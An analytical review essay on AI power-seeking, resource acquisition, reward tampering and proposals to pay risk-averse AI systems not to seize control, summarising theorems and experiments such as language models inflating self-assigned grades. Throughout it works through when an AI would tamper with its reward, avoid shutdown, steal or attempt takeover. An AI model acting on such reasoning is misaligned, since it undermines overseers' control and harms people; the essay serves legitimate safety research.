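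How small the risk must be depends on the agent's utilities, and the theorems assume almost nothing about them. Tarsney suggests that the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and much to lose by failing. That calculation requires a distribution of goals, the size of the loss from failure, and the probability of success at which an attempt becomes worthwhile.

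*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects more broadly that even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that many agents would pursue it, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but robbing a bank would conflict with others, such as fairness and the welfare of other people. An agent with several goals can likewise want more power but refuse to get it in ways that would seriously damage its other goals.

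In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the theorems assume little about the people who design AI systems. They may show what would happen if nobody used judgement in choosing an agent's goals, but designers do use judgement. Thorstad also objects that some theorems concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as seeking power over people.

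One reply is that the incentive does not depend on sampling goals at random. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent with a settled goal that takes time to achieve. If the agent sees no value in people's corrections, the chance that they will override the goal before it finishes lowers its expected success. Clark points out that this holds for any increasing utility function, so a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would also benefit from a lower chance of override. But Clark concedes that the size of the incentive remains an open question, and without knowing it nobody can say whether the agent would act. Tarsney replies instead that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

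That reply works only if the goals of real systems are at least somewhat like random ones. Thorstad doubts that training would produce goals extreme enough to cause a catastrophe. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because a model can recognise that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad draws the same distinction in the 2024 paper, and argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe needs to show that the motivation would be missing.

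Some work does start from training. Clark describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with its training and conclude that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical and does not test any trained system. It also leaves out how a system searches for plans. The forum post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* points out that an AI with even an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that would probably succeed and keep looking until it found a safe one.

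## Limited goals and resources held as a buffer

Before Bostrom wrote about instrumental convergence, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) listed acquiring resources among several "drives", tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot would want more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and it might break into computers or rob banks to get them.

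The robot's goal has no end, because there is always another game to win. Bostrom argues that giving the agent a goal it can finish may not stop it from acquiring resources.

### The agent that keeps checking

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to verify that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications, and then run the tests again. Each round adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, retells the book's version of the argument with ten paperclips instead of a million.

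Resources can also protect a result. Bostrom argues that an agent that cared only about one small region of space could still harvest the rest of the universe to build ever stronger defences around that region and computers to plan for it.

The argument has three premises: the agent never becomes completely certain of success, extra resources always reduce its remaining doubt, and getting them sacrifices nothing it values. The first is reasonable because instruments and memories can be wrong. Another test would plausibly help a little, though a deadline limits this. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips by noon, nothing the agent does after noon can affect whether it succeeded.

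Risk aversion over the final goal makes no difference here, because when the only outcomes are success and failure, every expected-utility agent wants the highest chance of success, however curved its utility function. A worst-case agent would have no reason to run the tests, because they never rule out failure.

The premise about the drawbacks of testing is the weakest. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt and each test halves the remaining doubt, but each test also has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the result, perhaps by alarming people who then intervene. The 13th test lowers the chance of failure by about 1.2 in a million, so it is just worth running. The 14th would lower it by only 0.6 in a million, so the agent stops. Converting a planet into testing equipment would presumably carry a risk much larger than one in a million.

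Bostrom accepts that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may not find it worthwhile, and that rivals of similar power complicate the decision. But Bostrom expects acquisition to become far easier as technology matures, because a single self-reproducing space probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. An agent that discounts the future might still expand, because it values distant resources less but also discounts the effort of sending a probe to get them.

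### Taking resources from places the agent does not value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove that under some conditions an agent takes resources from a place it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it puts on their final states. More resources make more actions available. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may need resources to get started but eventually returns them with some extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

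If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. This result is weak because an equally good plan might leave the region alone. But if the extra resources allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes them. An agent that cares slightly about the region still takes the resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

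In the toy example, each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. In a region it doesn't value, it burns all the bits, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere. In a region it values, it burns 0s or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 is left. Anyone living in either kind of region who liked its original pattern would lose it.

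This model is deterministic, so an agent with a limited goal would know when it had finished, and more resources could not improve the result. Only the weak theorem would then apply, so the agent might take the resources but would have no reason to. Bostrom's argument depends on the agent doubting that it has finished, which gives it a reason to take more. The theorems do not measure how much a small reduction in that doubt is worth.

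Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI would leave humanity alone only if Earth's resources were worth less to it than what it would lose by taking them. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Their argument is strong if the agent can always use more energy and nobody can stop it. But if the agent wants 32 paperclips and has already counted them several times, the extra energy is worth very little to it, and even a small chance of human resistance could outweigh the benefit.

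### Agents that accept "good enough"

Designers could instead change how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9, so being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough. Armstrong argues that such an agent might well turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility and rewriting itself could be easier than working out a complicated plan.

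Several commenters objected that a satisficer already at its target has no reason to change. Another described a case in which a satisficer would rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and average exactly 9, so she rewrites herself. She would not need to if she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, but she would have to commit to turning down the 9, as a maximiser would.

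A target for the average also doesn't discourage gambling. This satisficer finds a 90% chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, with a 10% chance of none, just as acceptable as 20 for certain. One commenter suggests putting the limit inside the utility function, so that the agent maximises the average of min(paperclips, 9). It would then rather make 9 paperclips than accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, even though that gamble averages 10. This agent is risk-averse over paperclips, but it is also a maximiser with a limited goal, which brings back the problem of endless checking.

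Requiring expected utility to stay above the target forever may not be safer. According to a reply in the same discussion, the AI would then blind itself or turn itself off once it reached the target, so that it could not receive bad news.

### How much a cautious agent saves

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon accepts that the drive for resources is general but argues that it is weaker than people might expect. One example is an agent that wants up to n copies of a particular genome. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is plenty, and the agent prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything.

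Economists have a theory of how much an agent should set aside when its future income is uncertain. Leland analysed this precautionary saving in 1968, and Kimball gave the motive a measure, called prudence, in 1990:

−u‴(w)/u″(w)

A prudent agent's utility function has a positive third derivative, so a loss raises the value of its next dollar by more than an equal gain lowers it. Uncertainty therefore makes future dollars more valuable on average, and the agent saves more. Risk aversion alone doesn't have this effect, because an agent with quadratic utility dislikes risk but the third derivative of its utility is zero, so uncertainty doesn't make it save more.

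For CARA utility, prudence equals α. Suppose an agent has an income of y now and will have y + ε later, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. There is no interest and no impatience. The agent chooses its savings s to maximise

u(y − s) + E[u(y + s + ε)].

At the best level of saving, an extra dollar is worth the same in both periods:

e^(−α(y − s)) = e^(−α(y + s)) · E[e^(−αε)].

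The last average is e^(α²σ²/2), and taking logarithms gives

s = ασ²/4.

With α = 0.01 and σ = 100, the agent saves 25. It treats its uncertain later income as equivalent to a guaranteed income 50 lower, and it spreads that shortfall evenly over the two periods. The buffer does not depend on y, so a rich agent saves as much as a poor one.

Saving doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Later income still has a standard deviation of 100, and the agent has only moved the whole range up by 25. It stops saving at that point because it also wants to spend money now, whereas Bostrom's paperclip agent has no other use for its resources.

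An AI that wants only modest resources can still steal them. Forethought warns that an overly risk-averse AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At a risk aversion of α = 0.01 the AI cooperates, but above about α = 0.07 it steals, because it is much more likely to get the $10.

### How quickly a buffer works

A classic problem in probability, gambler's ruin, shows how much safety a reserve can provide over an unlimited future. Suppose an agent makes an endless series of independent bets of one unit each and wins each with probability p = 0.6. Let r be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its current level. It may lose the next bet, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it moves up one and must later fall two units, which has probability r². So

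r = (1 − p) + pr².

The solutions are r = 1 and r = (1 − p)/p. Because the bets favour the agent, the second applies, so r = 2/3. To lose a reserve of k units, the agent must fall one unit k times, so the chance of ever losing it is (2/3)ᵏ. That is about 1.7% for 10 units and 0.03% for 20. Every further 10 units divide the risk by about 58.

Suppose each unit of reserve costs the agent 0.1% of the value of avoiding ruin. The agent will hold 15 units, because a 16th would reduce the risk of ruin by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the price falls by a factor of a thousand, it will hold 32. Cheaper resources make the agent want more, but each tenfold fall in price adds fewer than six units. The agent has no reason to stop acquiring resources only if they are completely free.

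Bostrom's space probe differs because a single launch brings in an enormous quantity of resources. The agent would then compare the downsides of launching with all of its remaining risk. With 32 units in reserve, that risk is about 2.3 in a million, so even unlimited resources would be worth no more than 2.3 millionths of the value of avoiding ruin. Launching the probe would not be worthwhile if it had a one-in-100,000 chance of provoking a fatal response.

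### When a modest buffer is not enough

These small reserves are enough only because the bets are independent, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that conditions are bad and the agent wins only 40% of its bets from the start. It would then eventually lose a reserve of any size, so its overall risk can never fall below 1%.

| Reserve | 60% chance of winning | 1% chance that conditions are bad | 55% chance of winning |
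|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1.7% | 2.7% | 13.4% |
| 20 units | 0.03% | 1.03% | 1.8% |
| 30 units | 0.0005% | 1.0005% | 0.2% |

*Chance of ever losing the whole reserve*

Shared shocks also increase precautionary saving. If the CARA agent above has ten projects, each with a standard deviation of 100, it saves 250 when they are independent and 2,500 when they all rise and fall together. It saves more because extra savings soften every bad outcome. The gambler gains almost nothing from holding more than 20 units, since a larger reserve only delays the ruin that bad conditions make inevitable.

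Rivals may also respond to a larger reserve. If the agent doubles its reserve from 10 units to 20, and their response cuts its chance of winning each bet from 60% to 55%, its risk of ruin rises slightly, from 1.7% to 1.8%.

Some hazards make a reserve useless. Omohundro expects AI systems to store their data redundantly and keep copies of themselves in different locations, because damage is usually local. This works well against fires and broken disks, but much less well against an operator who can find and delete every copy. An agent that has been switched off also cannot use the money it has saved.

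## Securing the reward signal

A reserve of resources protects what an agent achieves in the world. An agent that cares about reward can avoid bad outcomes more directly, by changing the physical process that computes and delivers its reward. Doing this instead of the task is called reward tampering. In the extreme case, called wireheading, the agent fixes its reward at a high value.

### Where an agent could interfere

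*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent gets its reward. Sensors gather information about the world, and a reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, turns it into a number that is sent to the agent. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so people often use feedback to train or correct the program while the agent is working.

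The agent could interfere at any of these points. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. A game-playing agent might alter the program that computes its score. Some versions of a Super Mario game, for example, have a bug that lets players run their own code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write an update that replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum reward.

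Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises total reward sets both to +1 and then collects everything. In another version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them and walking to the goal area.

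By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would raise the reward it receives. The incentive is weaker if the agent and the reward function share a sensor, because an agent that covers a shared camera, for example, can no longer see where it is going.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an agent that may have access to a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's inputs before they arrive. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability, in the agent's view, that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward from leaving it alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box can supply a constant reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses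 the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 on average, an agent that is risk-neutral over reward needs no more than 67% confidence that the box exists before trying to use it. If honest behaviour earns 0.9, it needs no more than 91%. A worst-case agent would wait until it was certain, since trying to use a box that isn't there might earn nothing.

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets utility from predicting its next input correctly. It uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence, which cuts it off from the world. An agent that dislikes variance for its own sake could do the same, because not observing the world may be the easiest way to avoid surprises. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because the box can't teach it anything about the world.

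A working box removes all of a reward-seeking agent's uncertainty about the original task, so its only remaining risk is losing control of the box. In a further model, the environment can overwrite the agent's code with a simple program that always sets the reward to 0. The agent can give itself a reward of 1 as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

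### Why an advanced agent might guard its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent could work this out for itself. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera records. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed so far.

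The agent can tell them apart by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The test will favour the camera, because the reward does in fact come through it. The agent then wants to control what the camera sees. In the interview, Cohen gives six assumptions behind the conclusion that this would end in disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
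2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't regard the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. If it is advanced enough, it can beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest it is possible to win.

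A small act of tampering would not be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent would have to stop them, and then guard against other threats. Cohen suggests that it would build defences against comets if doing so raised its chance of receiving the maximum reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. It would also compete with people for the energy they need to grow food. The researchers conclude, in a summary for general readers in The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

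The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to tamper, but the catastrophe depends on the last two. The comet defences would improve the agent's chances by only nine in ten million, so, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps counting paperclips, a one-in-a-million risk of provoking people to cut off its reward would be enough to deter it.

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that checks who won. But if an agent must already understand cameras and computers to do its job, the hypothesis that its reward depends on the camera adds little complexity. An interviewer suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could keep the camera hypothesis by adding an exception, though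 enough exceptions might make it too complicated for the agent to give it much weight. The fourth assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would use up too much of the time in which it could earn them.

A deeper objection is that agents trained with reward need not want reward. Alex Turner argued in a post called "Reward is not the optimization target" that training selects behaviour that earned reward in the past, and the resulting agent may care about something else. People are a possible example, since evolution selected them for having descendants and few try to have as many as possible. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and learns only from real lives, while a training algorithm can also test behaviour in imagined situations. Cohen adds that an agent that learns new tasks as it goes must treat some observation, such as a game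 score or a user saying "perfect", as evidence of what it is supposed to achieve, and it could tamper with that observation. This reply shows that such an agent would have something to tamper with, but not that training would make it care about the observation above everything else it had learned to value.

### What risk aversion adds

The agents in these arguments maximise average reward, so the incentive to tamper does not depend on risk aversion. Sometimes risk aversion makes no difference at all. Suppose honest work and tampering both pay either a high amount H or a low amount L. Honest work pays H with probability p, and tampering pays H with probability q. An expected-utility agent prefers tampering if

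q·u(H) + (1 − q)·u(L) > p·u(H) + (1 − p)·u(L).

For any increasing utility function, this reduces to q > p. The agent chooses whichever option has the better odds.

Risk attitude matters when the payoffs differ. Suppose honest work pays 80 or 100 with equal odds, while tampering pays 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, perhaps because the operators shut the agent down. If u(0) = 0, the agent tampers when its chance of success is above

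q* = ½[1 + u(80)/u(100)].

For a risk-neutral agent, u(80)/u(100) is 0.8 and the threshold is 90%. A concave utility function raises this ratio and therefore the threshold. For a CARA agent, the threshold is 93.6% when α = 0.01 and 99.4% when α = 0.05, so the chance of failure the agent will tolerate falls from 10% to 6.4% and 0.6%, respectively.

If tampering is certain to work, the order reverses, and the more risk-averse agent gives up more to tamper, as it did to remove the hazard completely.

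| Agent | Chance of success needed to tamper | Most it pays if tampering always works |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 90% | 10 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 93.6% | 10.5 |
| CARA, α = 0.05 | 99.4% | 12.4 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.1 | 98% | 20 |
| Worst-case | 100% | 20 |

If the agents must pay whether or not the tampering works, the CARA agent with α = 0.05 pays more than the risk-neutral agent only when the chance of success is above about 99.9%. Risk aversion therefore mostly deters tampering in this example, but it could stop deterring an agent that became able to tamper almost without fail.

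The deterrent works because failed tampering is worse than anything that can happen to an honest agent. Suppose instead that honest work is the earlier hazard gamble, with its 10% chance of yielding nothing, and that an agent whose tampering fails still receives 50. A risk-neutral agent now needs an 80% chance of success to tamper, but a CARA agent with α = 0.01 needs only 73.5%. With α = 0.05, the agent would tamper even if it were certain to fail, because it values the honest gamble at only about 45. If operators treated failed tampering leniently but left honest work risky, they would give the most risk-averse agents the strongest reason to tamper.

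### Agents that avoid the untried

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the best case that caution can prevent tampering. Their agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from its actions. It assigns every model a probability, and it sets aside the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total, such as 95%. It then judges each policy by the model in this group that is worst for it:

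choose π to maximise the minimum over ν of V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the average discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true. If every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent asks a mentor, who may be a person, to act for it. It may also ask when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

The agent is pessimistic about how the world works, which differs from risk aversion over reward in the usual sense. Within each model it averages reward in the ordinary way, so it will accept a gamble whose odds it knows.

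Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number that someone types at a keyboard or the operators' actual satisfaction. An ordinary agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent values seizing the keyboard no more highly than the model in which reward is satisfaction predicts, and that prediction would presumably be low because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and inconclusive.

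They do prove a more general theorem about events that have never happened. For any such event E, take the true model of the world and change it so that reward drops to 0 forever once E occurs. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the altered one. If β is high enough for the agent to take the altered model into account, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

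1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent gave the altered model at the start. The designers don't have to define E or even think of it. It could be the agent's first interference with its reward, provided that a program within the allowed limits on time and memory could detect it from the agent's history.

The guarantee can require β to be very close to 1. If w is one in a billion, being 99% sure that the agent won't cause E requires 1 − β to be at most one in 100 billion, so the agent must take seriously all but a tiny fraction of what it considers possible. Letting the mentor act for a long period first can help, because it raises the probability of the true model and the altered one together. The guarantee also requires the true model to be among those the agent considers, and the calculation is intractable with a rich set of models.

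Even then, the theorem protects only against the agent being the first to cause E. If the mentor causes E first, the theorem no longer applies. It also treats welcome innovations the same as disasters. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help, but they can't say how long this takes.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen recommends a more practical version of the idea, RAMBO, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes. In this method, one neural network looks for actions with high reward while another adjusts the model of the world to make the predicted reward low, but must still fit past data. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be safe. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep the theorem's protection, but they have not proved that any do.

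### Tampering by trained systems

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when tampering is easy and always works. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, Llama's reward for one-sentence news summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward was external, Llama's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

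In a third condition, the models still graded themselves, but the grade had no effect on their reward. Their grades for summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so more than half of the 0.92 gap may have been ordinary overconfidence. Tampering also did not always stop a model from doing the task, since Mistral still answered 75% of arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades.

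Africa and Ting suggest that the models inflated their grades most on summaries because the task is ambiguous, which makes the sure reward from tampering more attractive. Risk aversion could explain this, but so could the training, which rewarded a higher average. A model that awards itself 1 gains more on average when its expected honest score is 0.20 than when it is 0.75. These models are also small by current standards, and a larger one might not tamper, or might do so more subtly.

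Some language models have tampered with their own reward without being directly trained to. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites work by Denison and colleagues in which models did this after training in environments with exploitable rewards.

Metoyer's own experiments use much smaller agents to test whether a cap on reward prevents tampering. In one task, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also earns reward by relieving three artificial needs (to explore, to grasp and to open things) that grow over time. This relief can add at most 0.75 to its return in an episode. Without a way to tamper, the agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs at once, they learned it in only 2 of 80. In a second task, success fell from 20 of 20 runs to none.

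The cap did make abandoning the task a bad strategy. In every layout that Metoyer checked, some way of finishing the task earned more than 0.75, and the best strategies Metoyer found pressed the reset once or twice and still finished. But the trained agents failed to learn and kept choosing actions almost at random, which an analysis of the best strategy would not have predicted. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, the agents learned the first task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 runs out of 20.

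Africa and Ting did not vary the agents' attitude to risk, and neither did Metoyer. Tampering also never failed in their experiments, so the results do not show how high a chance of failure would deter a risk-averse agent.

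## Whether a risk-averse agent would gamble on seizing control

Unlike the tampering in these experiments, an AI system's attempt to seize control can fail, and people would then probably shut the system down. How much the risk of shutdown deters the system depends on what it would get by cooperating.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the risk of AI aggression depends mainly on how the system values cooperation compared with a gamble on aggression. If nobody can build reliably safe systems, developers might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it gets by succeeding at aggression.

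In a talk on this joint work, Salamon imagines an AI confined to a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a small reward, which the slides show as a lollipop. An AI that wants little will stay in the box if it values the lollipop almost as much as the universe and is sufficiently more than 80% sure of getting it. Salamon points out that people are often this cautious. When asked, most apparently choose a happy life for certain over a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years.

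Two cautious parties can therefore gain from a bargain, because both would rather split the universe evenly than toss a coin for all of it. Salamon adds that people may not keep their promises and that a strong enough AI would not need them. For these reasons, Salamon would not want humanity to depend on the scheme.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

In a 2026 Forethought report, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that AI companies apply this idea by training their systems to be risk-averse over resources and then paying them for their work in money or computing power. Each system could spend its pay on whatever it wanted, subject to some vetting. Companies would still try to give their systems good goals, and the payments would matter most if that failed.

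The proposal is meant to give a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, something to lose if it tries to seize control. Paying a risk-neutral AI enough to cooperate would be far too expensive, because if it had a 50% chance of seizing the universe, it would want more than half the universe in return. The AI probably wouldn't believe such a promise, and if people kept it, the AI might soon be able to take the rest.

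Suppose instead that the AI has CARA utility over its wealth w,

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

An attempt to seize control succeeds with probability p and brings a vast sum W, while failure leaves the AI with nothing. Cooperation brings a payment x with probability q, and nothing if people break their promise. Since u(0) = 0, the expected utilities are

attempt: p(1 − e^(−αW)), which is almost exactly p

cooperate: q(1 − e^(−αx)).

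The AI therefore attempts to seize control when

p > q(1 − e^(−αx)).

To prevent this, the payment must be at least

x = (1/α) ln[q/(q − p)],

which has a solution only if q is greater than p. The size of the prize has dropped out, because a CARA agent's utility can never exceed 1.

In Forethought's main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, the attempt has a 50% chance of success and the payment has a 51% chance of arriving. The formula gives the present value of all the AI's future pay as 100 × ln 51, or about $394 after rounding up. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, that equals about 10 cents a day. For a system that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, that is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models.

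A much less risk-averse AI would still accept a deal. With α = 0.000001, it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a coin flip for $2,001 or nothing, so it is close to risk-neutral about ordinary sums. It would need to be paid about $3.94 million to cooperate, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought expects a superintelligent system's daily work to be worth much more than that.

| Chance that the payment arrives | Payment needed, α = 0.01 | Payment needed, α = 0.000001 |
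|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |
| 50.1% | $622 | $6.2 million |
| 51% | $394 | $3.9 million |
| 60% | $179 | $1.8 million |
| 90% | $81 | $0.8 million |
| 100% | $69 | $0.7 million |

*Payments that deter an AI with a 50% chance of seizing control*

An AI would accept a smaller payment for a smaller concession. If finishing a piece of safety research would lower the AI's chance of success from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. Forethought recommends paying each copy of an AI, because the AI might run as many copies that each care only about their own pay.

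The model leaves out any dangers that seizing control would remove. It also assumes that training can produce an AI with these preferences. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* begins to test that assumption on a small language model.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion

Risk aversion alone does not make an AI willing to settle for a small share of the universe. An agent with utility √w is risk-averse, but its utility has no ceiling. With the same 50% and 51% chances, it would demand (0.50/0.51)², or 96%, of the universe, compared with 98% for a risk-neutral agent. The ceiling on CARA utility rules out such demands.

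Forethought's other reasons rest on the fact that a CARA agent's choices between gambles don't depend on its wealth or background risk. Paying the AI therefore doesn't make it more willing to take risks. Trainers can also tell whether it has chosen correctly between two gambles without knowing how much it thinks it owns, what it expects to earn later, or whether it counts its other copies' money as its own.

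The same property may stop an AI from reasoning its way out of risk aversion. Some risk-averse agents would refuse a favourable bet once but accept a hundred such bets together, because the wins and losses tend to cancel out. An agent like this, or a large group of its copies, could decide to behave as if it were risk-neutral. For a CARA agent, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, so if it refuses a bet once, it also refuses a hundred such bets together. With α = 0.01, a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100 is worth −$42 to the agent, and a hundred flips are worth −$4,200, even though they gain $500 on average.

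Forethought concedes that these preferences look unwise, since the AI chooses a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. But the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI with a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it poorer. This removes one reason for an AI to change its preferences, though an AI with other values might still find another.

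A very large α causes a different problem. As α grows, 1 − e^(−αx) approaches 1 for any positive sum, so the agent cares only about its chance of getting something. This is why the overly risk-averse AI in Forethought's earlier example steals an almost certain $10 rather than cooperating for a less certain $394. Making the $394 at least as certain as the $10 would solve the problem, because the AI would then cooperate at any level of risk aversion.

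### When control is more reliable than pay

In comments on the Forethought report, the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen doubts that an AI whose desires are easy to satisfy is necessarily safe. Mallen has written about systems that want only to score well or to stay in use. Such a system might still disempower people once doing so became the most reliable way to get what it wanted, even if people were happy to give it that.

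Thornley replies that a salary worth $800 gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt to seize control only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. This figure assumes the salary is certain. If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of being paid, the threshold falls to 0.9 × 0.9997, or about 90%.

Offering the agent more money barely raises the threshold. At q = 0.9, raising the offer from $394 to $800 moves the threshold from 88% to 90%, and no offer can raise it further. An agent this risk-averse will choose the more reliable option, even if that is seizing control.

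Splitting the pay can help much more. Suppose the AI expects ten payments of $80 instead of one of $800, and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving. The average of e^(−0.01x) for one payment is 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.8), or about 0.504. For the total of all ten, it is 0.504¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the threshold rises to 99.9%. But if a single event, such as a change of company policy, would stop all ten payments, the threshold is still 90%.

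Savings the AI would lose if its attempt failed have a similar effect. With $200 in savings and a 90% chance of another $394, its threshold is 98.4%, compared with 88% without the savings. A CARA agent ignores only the wealth it would keep whatever it did.

Both p and q are the AI's own estimates, so developers also have to convince it that they will pay. Forethought acknowledges that this is difficult, because developers control almost everything the AI sees and many people will make it false offers. It recommends actually paying AIs during training and use, keeping one channel free of false offers, and putting the commitments into public records that are hard to fake. A promise of a small salary is easier to believe than a promise of half the universe, because the AI knows that the company can easily afford the salary.

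None of this would deter an AI that was almost certain of success. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems might be that confident, but hopes that earlier ones would be deterred. Earlier systems would have to consider that an apparent opportunity might be a test, that they might be monitored, or that a training run might not have worked as well as it seemed. Developers could pay them to reveal their true goals, find security flaws and help align their successors.

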